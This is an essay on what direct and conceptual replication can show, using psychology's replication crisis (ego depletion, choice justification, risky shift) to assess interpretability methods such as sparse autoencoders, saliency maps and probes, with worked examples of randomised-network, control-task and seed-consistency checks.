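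The dispute in psychology became heated after 2011, when the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel admitted to inventing data and Daryl Bem used accepted research methods to produce evidence that people can respond to events that haven't happened yet. Few psychologists believed Bem, according to *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology* (Earp and Trafimow, 2015), and many began to wonder what else those methods could appear to prove. Then a Belgian team failed to replicate a famous experiment in which students walked more slowly down a corridor after reading words associated with old age. Nearly everyone agreed that psychology needed more replication, but they disagreed about which kind.

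Earp and Trafimow suggest that direct replication bears on a finding and conceptual replication on the theory behind it. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle what to do first when both the finding and the theory are in doubt.

### The case for repeating the procedure

An effect reported in a study can be due to luck, or to the researchers trying several analyses and reporting the best one. The obvious way to check is to run the same procedure again on new participants. If the effect disappears, a change in the procedure can't be the reason.

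When a conceptual replication fails, researchers can always blame the differences from the original study. Harold Pashler and Christine Harris argued in 2012 that this creates an asymmetry. Researchers count a success as support for the original claim, but they tend to attribute a failure to something important they changed, and they may not publish it. A field that relies on conceptual replication can therefore collect a long list of successes for an effect that doesn't exist.

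Part of this asymmetry is reasonable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a sound test of a claim succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 5 per cent of the time if it is false. A failure is then 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, times as likely if the claim is false. Now suppose there is an even chance that a changed procedure doesn't test the claim at all, in which case it succeeds 5 per cent of the time regardless. If the claim is true, the changed procedure succeeds with probability

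½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.425,

and fails with probability 0.575. A success is 0.425/0.05 = 8.5 times as likely if the claim is true, while a failure is only 0.95/0.575 ≈ 1.65 times as likely if it is false. So a reader should indeed give a conceptual success more weight than a conceptual failure.

Giving the failure no weight is a mistake. If five groups each change the procedure in their own way, and one succeeds while four fail, the combined ratio is 8.5/1.65⁴, or about 1.1. Together, the five studies barely change how likely the claim is, but someone who hears only about the success will think the evidence favours it by 8.5 to 1. If all five had been sound direct replications, one success and four failures would have given a ratio of about 0.03, which is strong evidence against the claim.

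Supporters of direct replication disagree about who should do it. Joseph Cesario argued in 2014 that the original laboratory should go first, because a failure elsewhere might be due to an unknown difference between laboratories. Daniel Simons replied that other laboratories have to do it, because an effect that only one laboratory can produce may come from a quirk of that laboratory. Simons's standard seems right for an interpretability method, since a method that works only for its inventors is of little use to others.

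### The case for changing the procedure

Every experiment tests an idea together with a particular way of putting it into practice. Crandall and Sherman (2016), in *On the scientific superiority of conceptual replications for scientific progress*, take this point from the physicist Pierre Duhem and conclude that repeating an experiment can never separate the two. Any flaw in the procedure will be present in each repetition.

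Their best example is a 1956 experiment by Jack Brehm. Participants rated household goods, chose between two of them, and then rated everything again. They tended to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower, which Brehm took as a sign that people justify their choices to themselves. Other laboratories repeated the result for five decades. In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that ratings are imprecise and that a choice is evidence of what a person already preferred. The second ratings would therefore tend to favour the chosen item more than the first did, even if nobody's preferences had changed. The repetitions couldn't have exposed this problem because they all sorted people by their choices in the same way.

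Flawed materials can persist in the same way. In 1961 James Stoner found that people who discussed a set of imaginary dilemmas in a group made riskier recommendations than they had made alone. Dozens of psychologists studied this "risky shift" over the next decade, many of them using Stoner's dilemmas, which favoured risk. When Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni used other materials in 1969, they found that discussion makes groups more extreme in whichever direction they already lean. Stoner's result was real, but psychologists had mistaken one case of this broader effect for a general shift towards risk.

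A different procedure can also persuade sceptics when repeating the original one would not. In the 1670s Ole Rømer inferred that light has a finite speed from the timing of eclipses of one of Jupiter's moons. He repeated his observations for years, but critics such as Giovanni Cassini had other explanations that fitted the new observations just as well. Many remained unconvinced until 1729, when James Bradley calculated a broadly similar speed from small apparent shifts in the positions of stars.

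Stroebe and Strack (2014), in *Alleged Crisis and Illusion of Exact Replication*, add that the same procedure may not test the same thing twice. In a 1959 experiment, women had to read obscene words aloud as an embarrassing initiation to a group. Today's students might find that funny, and then repeating the procedure exactly would no longer test the effects of embarrassment. Stroebe and Strack suggest that something similar may have happened in Belgium, because the French words could have had different associations or people may no longer have thought of the old as slow.

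Stroebe and Strack admit that this is speculation. Almost any failed replication took place at a different time and with different people, so a defender of the theory can always find a difference to blame. Their remedy is a separate check that the procedure produced the intended condition, for example a test of whether the words brought slowness to mind. If the words did so and people still walked at their usual speed, that would count against the theory.

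Stroebe and Strack also accept that direct replication is the right choice for an applied question, such as whether a drug works. Giving patients a different drug would not answer that question. Much of interpretability is applied in this sense. Someone who wants to use a particular autoencoder to find dangerous features needs to know whether that autoencoder can find them, and similar results from a different one elsewhere are weak evidence that it can. The claim that a network really represents concepts as directions is more like a theory, and repeating one procedure is a weak test of it.

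### Attempts to recast the dispute

In 2009, Stefan Schmidt listed five purposes that a replication can serve: to check that a result wasn't due to chance, to check that it wasn't an artefact, to guard against fraud, to see whether the result holds in another population, and to test the same hypothesis with a different procedure. Zwaan, Etz and colleagues point out in *Making Replication Mainstream* that no single study can serve all five. On this view, it makes little sense to ask which kind of replication is better without first asking which error someone is worried about.

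Zwaan and colleagues also give a more practical definition of direct replication: it has to reproduce only the elements that are necessary for the effect according to current theory. If an experiment used students in Michigan, repeating it with students in Florida is a direct replication unless someone has a reason to think they would behave differently, in which case it is conceptual. They would prefer to call conceptual replications "extensions" or "alternative tests", because people who use one word for both activities can disagree about whether an effect has replicated without noticing that they mean different things.

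This definition makes the classification depend on what people believe at the time. When someone thinks of a new way a shared dataset could produce a result, a study that everyone had regarded as a repetition, because the difference in its data seemed irrelevant, may turn out to have been an important test.

The philosopher Edouard Machery went further in 2020 and argued that psychologists should drop the distinction. An experiment has participants, treatments, measurements and a setting. For each of these, the researchers may care only about the ones they used, or they may treat them as a sample from a larger population. In Machery's account, replicating the experiment means drawing a new sample from the same population. In one of his examples, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people 15 probability problems to see whether people reason better with frequencies than with percentages.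 The researchers cared about such problems in general, so an experiment with 15 new ones would be a replication, as would one with new people. Someone testing a particular drug cares only about that drug, so an experiment with another drug would be an extension.

Critics doubt that Machery's resampling account dissolves the dispute. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, argue that it treats the purposes and types of replication much as earlier work on replication's functions did, and that it too narrowly limits what one may generalise from a replication. Matarese, in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, considers the old distinction meaningful and calls Machery's replacement a misleading "semantic shift".

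Whatever its merits as a definition, Machery's account suggests that it is useful to ask what population an interpretability study's networks are a sample of. If a group tests two models from the same family and then makes a claim about language models in general, its sample is small and fairly uniform. A second group that tests a third model from that family adds less evidence for that claim than one might expect from a separate group.

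Uljana Feest raised a more basic problem in 2019. Researchers can't say that two procedures test the same concept unless they already understand the concept well enough to know that both capture it. In a young field, that understanding is often what they are trying to gain. Feest recommends that researchers spend less effort on replication and more on testing specific hypotheses about what could be going wrong in their experiments.

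This problem is real for interpretability, where researchers still disagree about what a feature is, but it doesn't make replication pointless. If researchers state in advance that two procedures should agree because both measure the same thing, they risk being wrong, and they will learn something about their concept if the procedures disagree. They also need results that recur reliably before they can investigate errors, because they can't find the cause of an effect that comes and goes.

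Irvine describes how to make such comparisons more informative by predicting how the results should differ. One measure of poverty is based on an income threshold, and another on whether people can afford a customary way of life. Researchers expected the second to miss some poverty among older people. Once they allowed for this, the two measures picked out similar groups, which supported both the measures and the researchers' understanding of their faults.

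We can make a similar prediction from the size of an autoencoder's dictionary. When Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary of 512 features, they found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. With 4,096 features they found three, which responded to letters, digits and passages that encode readable text. So if one group finds one base64 feature and another finds three, their results may still agree if the first group used the smaller dictionary. If the first group used the larger one, the mismatch would need another explanation.

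### Ego depletion

Ego depletion is the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply, so people who have just used some do worse at the next task that requires it. In a 1998 experiment by Roy Baumeister and colleagues, hungry students sat in front of fresh chocolate biscuits. Those who had to eat radishes instead of the chocolate later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those who were allowed the chocolate kept going for about 19.

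Other psychologists replaced nearly every part of this experiment. They depleted people by having them suppress their emotions or control their thoughts, and measured the results with anagrams, handgrips and many other tasks. In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests from 83 studies. The average effect was d = 0.62, where d is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect this large means about 73 per cent of rested people do better than the average depleted person, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

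The support for this psychological theory was unusually varied. Then Hagger helped to lead a direct test, published in 2016, in which 23 laboratories ran the same computerised procedure on 2,141 people, following a plan fixed in advance. The average effect was d = 0.04, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15, which excludes anything close to 0.62.

Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs replied that the laboratories had used the wrong procedure. Participants had to respond to words containing the letter e, except when the e was next to another vowel or one letter away from one. In the older pencil-and-paper version, people first crossed out every e for a while, which built a habit they then had to resist. The computerised version left out this stage, so participants may have had little to resist. Stroebe and Strack had this kind of objection in mind, and it deserves consideration,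 because a direct replication of one procedure can't show that every other procedure fails too.

A larger project, led by Vohs herself, gave the defenders a better chance of finding the effect. Each of 36 laboratories used one of two procedures, testing 3,531 people in total. The planned analysis, published in 2021, found d = 0.06. The data were about four times as likely under no effect as under the project's alternative hypothesis of an effect around 0.3. When the researchers put back the participants whom their rules had excluded, the effect rose to 0.08 and became statistically significant. In the same year, Junhua Dang and colleagues reported a significant effect of 0.10 from 12 laboratories using another pair of tasks.

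These results don't rule out a small effect. Even 3,531 people are too few to reliably tell an effect of 0.06 from zero, which would take about 4,400 in each group. But the dispute is now over whether there is a very small effect or none, whereas the 198 varied tests had suggested an effect many times larger.

Varying the procedure seems to have offered little protection against false positives because it also gave researchers more chances to succeed by luck. There were many ways to deplete people and to measure the result, so someone whose experiment failed could reasonably suspect the choice of task and try another. If mostly the successes were published, the effect would appear to survive every change of procedure.

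Interpretability researchers can attribute a failure to the model, the layer, the sparsity penalty, the dictionary size or the score. Successes in varied settings are more convincing if at least one of them comes from a fixed procedure that other groups have run with the same result.

### Networks are easier to copy than people

Some of the psychologists' difficulties disappear when the subject is a neural network. Nobody can return a student to their state of mind before an experiment, but anyone with a network's weights can run it on the same text repeatedly. With the original code and seed, they should get nearly the same numbers. Exact repetition is therefore easy, but it detects little beyond a misreported result.

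Stroebe and Strack's concern that the same procedure can test something different still applies when researchers move to a new network. Suppose a group copies the sparsity coefficient λ from an earlier study, but the new model's activations are twice as large. If the features are also twice as active, the reconstruction error becomes four times as large, because it is squared, while the sparsity penalty only doubles:

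4‖h − ĥ‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁ = 4(‖h − ĥ‖² + (λ/2)‖z‖₁).

The penalty is now effectively half as strong as in the original study, so the autoencoder will probably use more features at a time. If the group then reports that its features are hard to interpret, it has copied the value of λ without reproducing the sparsity that value was meant to produce. A better replication would adjust λ until about as many features are active as before, and report this. That serves the same purpose as checking that a list of words brings slowness to mind.

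### The two studies of 2023, item by item

The two sparse autoencoder studies drew on the same earlier work, and the teams had some contact, so their shared choice of method counts as only one piece of evidence. Their experiments can still serve as replications of each other, and their value as replications depends on how they differed. The table compares the main choices of Cunningham and colleagues (the Pythia study) with those of Bricken and colleagues (the one-layer study), and shows which of the four claims from the opening section each difference helps to test. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the MLP layer is the part of a transformer that contains its neurons.

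| Item | Pythia study | One-layer study | Claim that the difference tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream | MLP layer | Reproducibility in another part of a network |
| Language model | Two public models, with 6 and 24 layers | One layer, trained for the study | Reproducibility in another network |
| Autoencoder's training data | About 10 million tokens (5 to 50 million across runs) | 8 billion tokens | Reproducibility with much more or less data |
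| Encoder and decoder | Tied (one matrix for both) | Untied (two matrices) | Reproducibility with another design |
| Features that stop activating | Left alone | Restarted during training | Reproducibility with another design |
| Interventions | Switching features off, patching them | Switching features off, forcing them on | Causal claim |
| Loss | Squared error plus sparsity penalty | The same | None |
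| Source of text | The Pile | The Pile | None |
| Automated labelling | OpenAI's technique, with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | OpenAI's technique, with Claude | Only whether the result depends on one labelling model |

The difference in language models rules out the fairly plausible rival explanation that only one-layer models have linear features. Features in a one-layer model affect the output approximately linearly, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that this makes linear features more likely there than in deeper networks. They cite the work on models with several layers as a reason to think their result generalises. That is a fair use of the Pythia study, because its success would have been surprising if only one-layer models had such features.

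The difference between the residual stream and the MLP layer is harder to interpret, because Cunningham and colleagues tried both. They report "mixed success" with MLP layers, where many features were easier to interpret than neurons but many others never activated. In one dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half were active enough to label. By contrast, only 168 of the 4,096 features in Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary were inactive on all of the 100 million examples they checked.

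The Pythia study alone left it unclear whether its poor MLP results came from the training recipe or from sparse autoencoders themselves. The one-layer study suggests that the recipe was the cause. It doesn't show which part, because it used untied matrices, restarted inactive features and trained on at least 160 times as much data, all in a different model. Cunningham and colleagues had some evidence about the matrices, since they kept more MLP features when they untied them. Separating the other causes would require changing them one at a time.

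Both teams scored their labels with the same technique but chose the test passages differently. Cunningham and colleagues mixed passages that strongly activated a feature with random ones. Bricken and colleagues included passages from across the whole range of activation, because a neuron with several meanings can appear to have only one if people look only at its strongest examples. Bricken and colleagues' features still scored better than neurons, so the good scores don't seem to depend on choosing passages that favour features. When Cunningham and colleagues repeated their test with only random passages, the scores fell, but their features still did better than the alternatives, especially in the early layers.

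The interventions come closest to a conceptual replication in the psychologists' sense. When Cunningham and colleagues switched off a feature for apostrophes, the model mainly became less likely to predict an "s" next. When Bricken and colleagues switched off a feature for Arabic script, their model became worse at predicting Arabic text, and when they held the feature at its highest value, it produced Arabic text. Cunningham and colleagues also patched features in sentences about who gave something to whom. They changed the model's answer with fewer patches than they needed with principal components, an older way of finding directions in data.

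The training loss doesn't directly reward any of these effects, so they are good evidence that some features affect what the models do. But the evidence covers few features. Bricken and colleagues say they chose features that were easy to analyse for detailed study, and the apostrophe feature was also a selected example. Two groups that each search thousands of features for a clear case are likely to find one, even if the typical feature has much less effect.

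The comparison gives almost no support to the trained-network claim, because both teams studied trained networks and only Bricken and colleagues also ran the method on a randomised one. It gives little more support to the usefulness claim. The patching experiment included a simpler method for comparison, but neither study tested the autoencoder on a practical task against the best available alternative.

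Neither study directly replicated the other. To do so, one team would have had to follow the other's procedure on the same model, or on one that differed only in ways nobody thought important. Bricken and colleagues came close to this within their own study. They trained a second one-layer model from a different seed, trained a separate autoencoder for it, and looked for the closest match to each feature of the first. The median correlation between matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for matched neurons.

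Together, the two studies are a conceptual replication of the broad claim that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features in language models and that some of those features affect the output. A reader who doubts the text or labelling technique that both studies used would need a study that changes it.

### Matching the replication to the error

Most rediscoveries change several things at once. This lets a successful second study rule out several errors together, but it makes a failure hard to explain. The table therefore lists each change separately.

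| What the second study changes | Example | Error it can expose | Error it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | A second one-layer model, trained from a different seed | A lucky training run | A training recipe that gives the same artefact every time |
| Model | The Pythia models after the one-layer model | A peculiarity of one network | A quirk of the text that both models learned from, or a test that a useless method would pass on any network |
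| Implementation | The 2023 replication of Conjecture's experiment on artificial data, mostly with new code | A bug, or a setting that the original report left out | A flaw in the design of the method or the test |
| Method, for the same claim | Switching off a feature to check a label that came from reading passages | An artefact of the original method | An assumption that both methods share |

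## Checking whether the agreement comes from the method or from the model

Researchers can test whether a shared result comes from the network or from the procedure by removing one possible source and checking whether the result disappears. Four such controls take little effort to run on most interpretability methods.

| Control | If the result stays the same | If the result changes |
|---|---|---|
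| Give the network random weights | Training didn't produce it, so it comes from the method, the network's architecture or the text | It depends on something the network learned, which may or may not affect behaviour |
| Scramble the labels | A probe can score well without the concept | The score depends on the real labels |
| Change the seed | It wasn't luck, but the training recipe may still produce it every time | It was luck, or it was one of several equally good answers |
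| Change the training recipe | The part that changed isn't responsible | The old recipe produced it, or the new one is worse at finding it |

Comparing the methods' formulas is another check, and it needs no experiment. If two methods are the same calculation under different names, their agreement follows from algebra and is not evidence about the network.

### The rare-feature direction

In 2023, Neel Nanda trained sparse autoencoders to replicate a study of a one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues had recently published. About 60 per cent of his features each activated on fewer than one token in 10,000. Bricken and colleagues had also found such features, which had no obvious meaning and made up most of the dictionary in their widest autoencoders.

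Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines what switches it on, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Nanda found that nearly all the rare features had the same encoder direction, with 97.5 per cent having a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the rare features' average encoder direction. Their decoder directions had little in common. He looked for a meaning in the texts that most activated these features and didn't find one.

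Nanda trained another autoencoder from a new seed to test whether the encoder direction shared by the first one's rare features was a quirk of the training process or a property of the language model. The new autoencoder's rare features also shared an encoder direction, which had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Two random directions in the layer's 2,048-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2048, or 0.02, so chance couldn't explain the match. Nanda thought this was the strangest of his results. He took it as a sign that the autoencoders had found something real, though he still suspected that the training process was involved.

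Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) proposed an explanation the following February. The autoencoders in the one-layer study subtracted a learned offset c, the pre-encoder bias, from the activations before encoding them:

z = ReLU(W(h − c) + b).

Some of the model's neurons are weakly active on almost all text. For each of these neurons, h − c has nearly the same nonzero value on every input. We call the list of these values k.

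Now consider a feature that never found a useful decoder direction. Whenever it activates, it makes the reconstruction no better and adds to the sparsity penalty, so training makes it less active. If x = h − c is the current input and w is the feature's row of W, each such step changes its weights and bias by

w → w − ηx and b → b − η,

where η is a small positive number. Over many steps, training pushes the weights on most neurons towards zero. The constant values k are part of every x, however, so their contributions add up, and w ends up pointing along −k. This works like a large negative bias. If 100 neurons have a constant value of 0.05 and the feature gives each of them a weight of −2, they lower its score by 10 on every input, and it almost never activates.

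Every failed feature goes through the same process, so they all end up with the same encoder direction. Nothing makes their decoder directions align, which fits Nanda's finding that they looked unrelated.

A new seed doesn't change which neurons are weakly active, and both of Nanda's autoencoders had the same kind of offset and penalty. Failed features would therefore drift towards −k from almost any starting point. The direction was about as likely to reappear if the training setup had produced it as if it stood for a concept, so its reappearance had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

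In hindsight, another of Nanda's experiments was more informative. He trained an autoencoder while forcing its weights to stay perpendicular to the shared direction, and it developed a new cluster of rare features that shared a different direction. This is hard to explain if the original direction represented a concept, but easy to explain if failed features switch off using whatever direction is available. One reader suggested at the time that the rare features were becoming completely inactive, which is close to the later explanation.

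Anthropic confirmed some implications of the account on larger models but asked readers to treat it like remarks at a lab meeting. The most direct test would be to remove only the pre-encoder bias and see whether the shared direction disappears. Nanda was also partly right, because the direction does reflect which of the language model's neurons are weakly active, though people don't train autoencoders to find that sort of fact.

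### Saliency methods that were the same method

Researchers working on image classifiers had met these problems some years earlier. A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by its importance to the network's decision. By 2017 there were many ways to compute one, and the maps often looked alike. Researchers could naturally have taken this resemblance as confirmation that the methods worked.

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) looked for a mathematical reason for the agreement. One popular method, gradient times input, multiplies each pixel's value by the rate at which the output changes with it. Another, ε-LRP, starts with the output score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. Although the two methods sound different, Ancona and colleagues proved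 that ε-LRP is gradient times input with the slope f′(z) of each unit's activation function replaced by the ratio f(z)/z.

For the ReLU function, the slope and the ratio are both 1 when z is positive and both 0 when z is negative. So in a network whose units are all ReLUs, the two methods give the same map for every image, as other researchers had already proved in 2016. If the network also has no bias terms, a method called DeepLIFT also gives that map if it uses a blank image for comparison. Integrated gradients does too, because it averages the gradient along a straight line from the blank image to the real one, and in such a network the gradient is constant along that line.

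Four groups could have used these four methods on one such network and agreed on every pixel, whether or not the map was any good. With other activation functions, the methods can give different maps. For tanh at z = 2, the slope is 0.07 and the ratio of output to input is 0.48, so agreement between gradient times input and ε-LRP would be less certain in advance. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) brought many more methods into a common framework and also found gradient times input and ε-LRP "essentially the same" in ReLU networks.

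The same check is useful for language models. Suppose one group computes a steering vector v by subtracting one average activation from another, and a second group fits a linear probe to the same data using linear discriminant analysis. The probe's direction is Σ⁻¹v, where Σ describes how the activations vary around their averages. If they vary equally in every direction, the probe points in the same direction as the steering vector, so the groups were bound to agree.

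### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that any method for explaining a trained network should pass. In the weight test, they replaced the network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it predicted more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. The network could do this only by memorising them, so its maps should have differed from those of one trained on the correct labels.

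Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which highlights regions of an image using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM failed. Their maps barely changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using a trained network.

The two failures were also not independent. Guided GradCAM multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map, so anyone who cited the agreement between the two guided methods would have counted guided backpropagation twice.

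For integrated gradients and gradient times input, visual inspection and rank correlation gave different results. A bird was still visible in the maps after many layers had been randomized, because both methods multiply by the input image, so two people judging the maps by eye could easily have agreed that they were fine. But the signs of the pixel scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same sudden drop for integrated gradients.

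Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the test results depended partly on the images. In a standard set of handwritten digits, each image contains only a digit. A random network may also respond to the digit, in which case a good method should highlight it for both the trained and the random network. They therefore designed tasks on which a trained network should respond to something that an untrained one would not. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the one that belonged to a particular group. Guided backpropagation did as well as plain gradients, highlighting only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the untrained one.

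This is a fair defence of guided backpropagation as a method, since it shows that the maps can depend on training. But if a map of a digit looks the same for a trained network and a random one, it can't show what the network learned about digits, whatever the reason. Yona and Greenfeld accept that principle, and their main conclusion is that passing the tests isn't enough to show which method is better. Groups that use a random network as a control should run it on the task their claim is about, preferably one where training should make a visible difference.

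### Control tasks for probes

A probe needs a further control because it is itself trained, and may learn the task instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn on its own. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of a language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. No language model could have learned these labels in advance, so a probe has to memorise them. They defined

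selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Groups using any of these probes would agree that ELMo represents parts of speech with about 97 per cent accuracy. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on meaningless labels, so its score is much weaker evidence. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps a probe that memorises.

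The probe may not be responsible for everything it gets right on the control task, because activations that identify a word contain all the information needed to look up its random label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a different kind of probe, which scored 74.5 per cent on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested it was the most selective. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to examine a probe more closely, but it doesn't prove that the probe's result is meaningless.

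The most useful control depends on which shortcut the probe could have taken. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would work when patched in. States from early in the reasoning worked more often than later ones, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. To test this, one control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, all 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so position alone can't explain their results.

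The size of a control's score also has to be read correctly. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, studied a common test of what word embeddings contain, which is to predict the properties people list for a thing, such as that a dog barks. With one set of 541 concepts, the method scored 0.25. When the researchers shuffled the properties, it still scored 0.10, which they describe as nearly the same, although it is less than half. Their description makes more sense relative to the best score the method could have reached, which was 0.27 for the real properties and only 0.13 for the shuffled ones. The control shows that the method can get some of its original score without any knowledge of meaning, but not that it can get all of it that way.

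### Autoencoders trained on untrained networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the weight test to sparse autoencoders. The researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each model. Some versions had entirely random weights, and another kept the trained embeddings of the input tokens but randomised the rest. A language model then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and used the labels to identify the tokens that activated each feature.

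In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each token fed to the trained model with fresh random noise, so that the same word got a different input each time it appeared. In the smallest models, the trained version did score better. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear gap when they ran this control on a one-layer model, but their result couldn't guarantee that the scores would still be meaningful in larger models.

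The features themselves were not alike. For each one, Heap and colleagues measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on a given token. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to 16 tokens has an entropy of 4. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In the randomised models it stayed low, which means that most features simply detected one token or a few. Such features are easy to label, so they score well.

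Text may supply most of the structure these autoencoders find. Individual words are rare, and a random network seems to preserve or even increase that sparsity. Other researchers found that autoencoders did much better on trained than on random networks when the input was chess games, where useful concepts needn't be rare. So if two groups report that their features are easy to label, their agreement may come from the structure of English text. Heap and colleagues claim only that the usual average scores can't show whether autoencoders find anything more in trained models.

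### Autoencoders with random parts

Another check is to randomise the autoencoder and leave the language model unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained three restricted autoencoders on the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and another kept its encoder fixed at random values. The third, a "soft-frozen" version, could adjust its decoder directions but had to keep each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

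These versions closely matched ordinary autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a language model could label their features and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model's output. But the close matches come mostly from the soft-frozen version, which is less restricted than it sounds. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A cosine of 0.6 is large in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, where random directions have a cosine of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen version can still learn a lot.

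The fully frozen versions did worse on most tests. With a fixed random decoder, an autoencoder accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 85 per cent for a normal one, and its editing score was 0.57 to 0.62. But it matched the normal autoencoder, at 0.70, on a test that uses the single feature that best predicts a concept such as sentiment. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. Among 73,728 features, some will track almost any concept by chance, which is the same problem as in the dead salmon study. If the features' scores followed a bell curve, the best of that many would typically be more than four standard deviations above average.

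Their experiment on artificial data is in some ways more worrying. Researchers at Conjecture, Heap and colleagues, and others had earlier found that autoencoders recover known features from such data, but they usually tested only about twice as many features as dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many features as dimensions, which is closer to how people build autoencoders for language models, and made some features much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variation. Three of them, including the matryoshka autoencoder, recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of features to be active at a time, recovered 43 per cent.

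The earlier groups were right about the data they used. But they had all tested an easy case, so their agreement was weak evidence about harder ones. Changing a single number in the setup revealed more than another replication would have.

### Agreement across seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how many features two autoencoders share when only the seed differs. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Autoencoders with about 32,000 features, trained on one layer of a small Pythia model, shared 42 per cent of their features. Those with 131,000 features,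 trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent.

Training with more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. Across nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Some of these features were intelligible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the most similar feature in another autoencoder had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. So a second group's failure to find a feature doesn't show that the first group imagined it.

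Two studies can also agree because they share a random seed. Another team had matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using a public collection of autoencoders from Google DeepMind. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same seed, and they concluded that the matches probably depended on this. Suppose two decoder directions start at the same random point, and each still has a cosine of 0.8 with it after training. Even if the changes from training are unrelated, the two directions will have a cosine of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other, just short of the threshold for a shared feature. Groups that use the same software could share a default seed without noticing, so a record of what their studies have in common should include the seed as well as the code and data.

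Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, replied that low consistency isn't inevitable. They paired the features of two autoencoders in much the same way and took the average similarity,

consistency = (1/n) Σ |cos(dᵢ, d′ᵢ)|,

where dᵢ and d′ᵢ are the decoder directions of the i-th pair. With well-chosen settings, TopK autoencoders on a small Pythia model reached about 0.80.

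This 80 per cent can't be compared directly with the earlier 42 because the two numbers measure different things. An average cosine of 0.80 could mean that four-fifths of the features match perfectly and the rest not at all, or that every feature matches fairly well. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary, of about 16,000 features, and chose the settings that made each type of autoencoder most consistent. Features' average cosine with their partners ranged from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most common, so someone who wants to detect a rare and dangerous behaviour may have to rely on the least consistent features.

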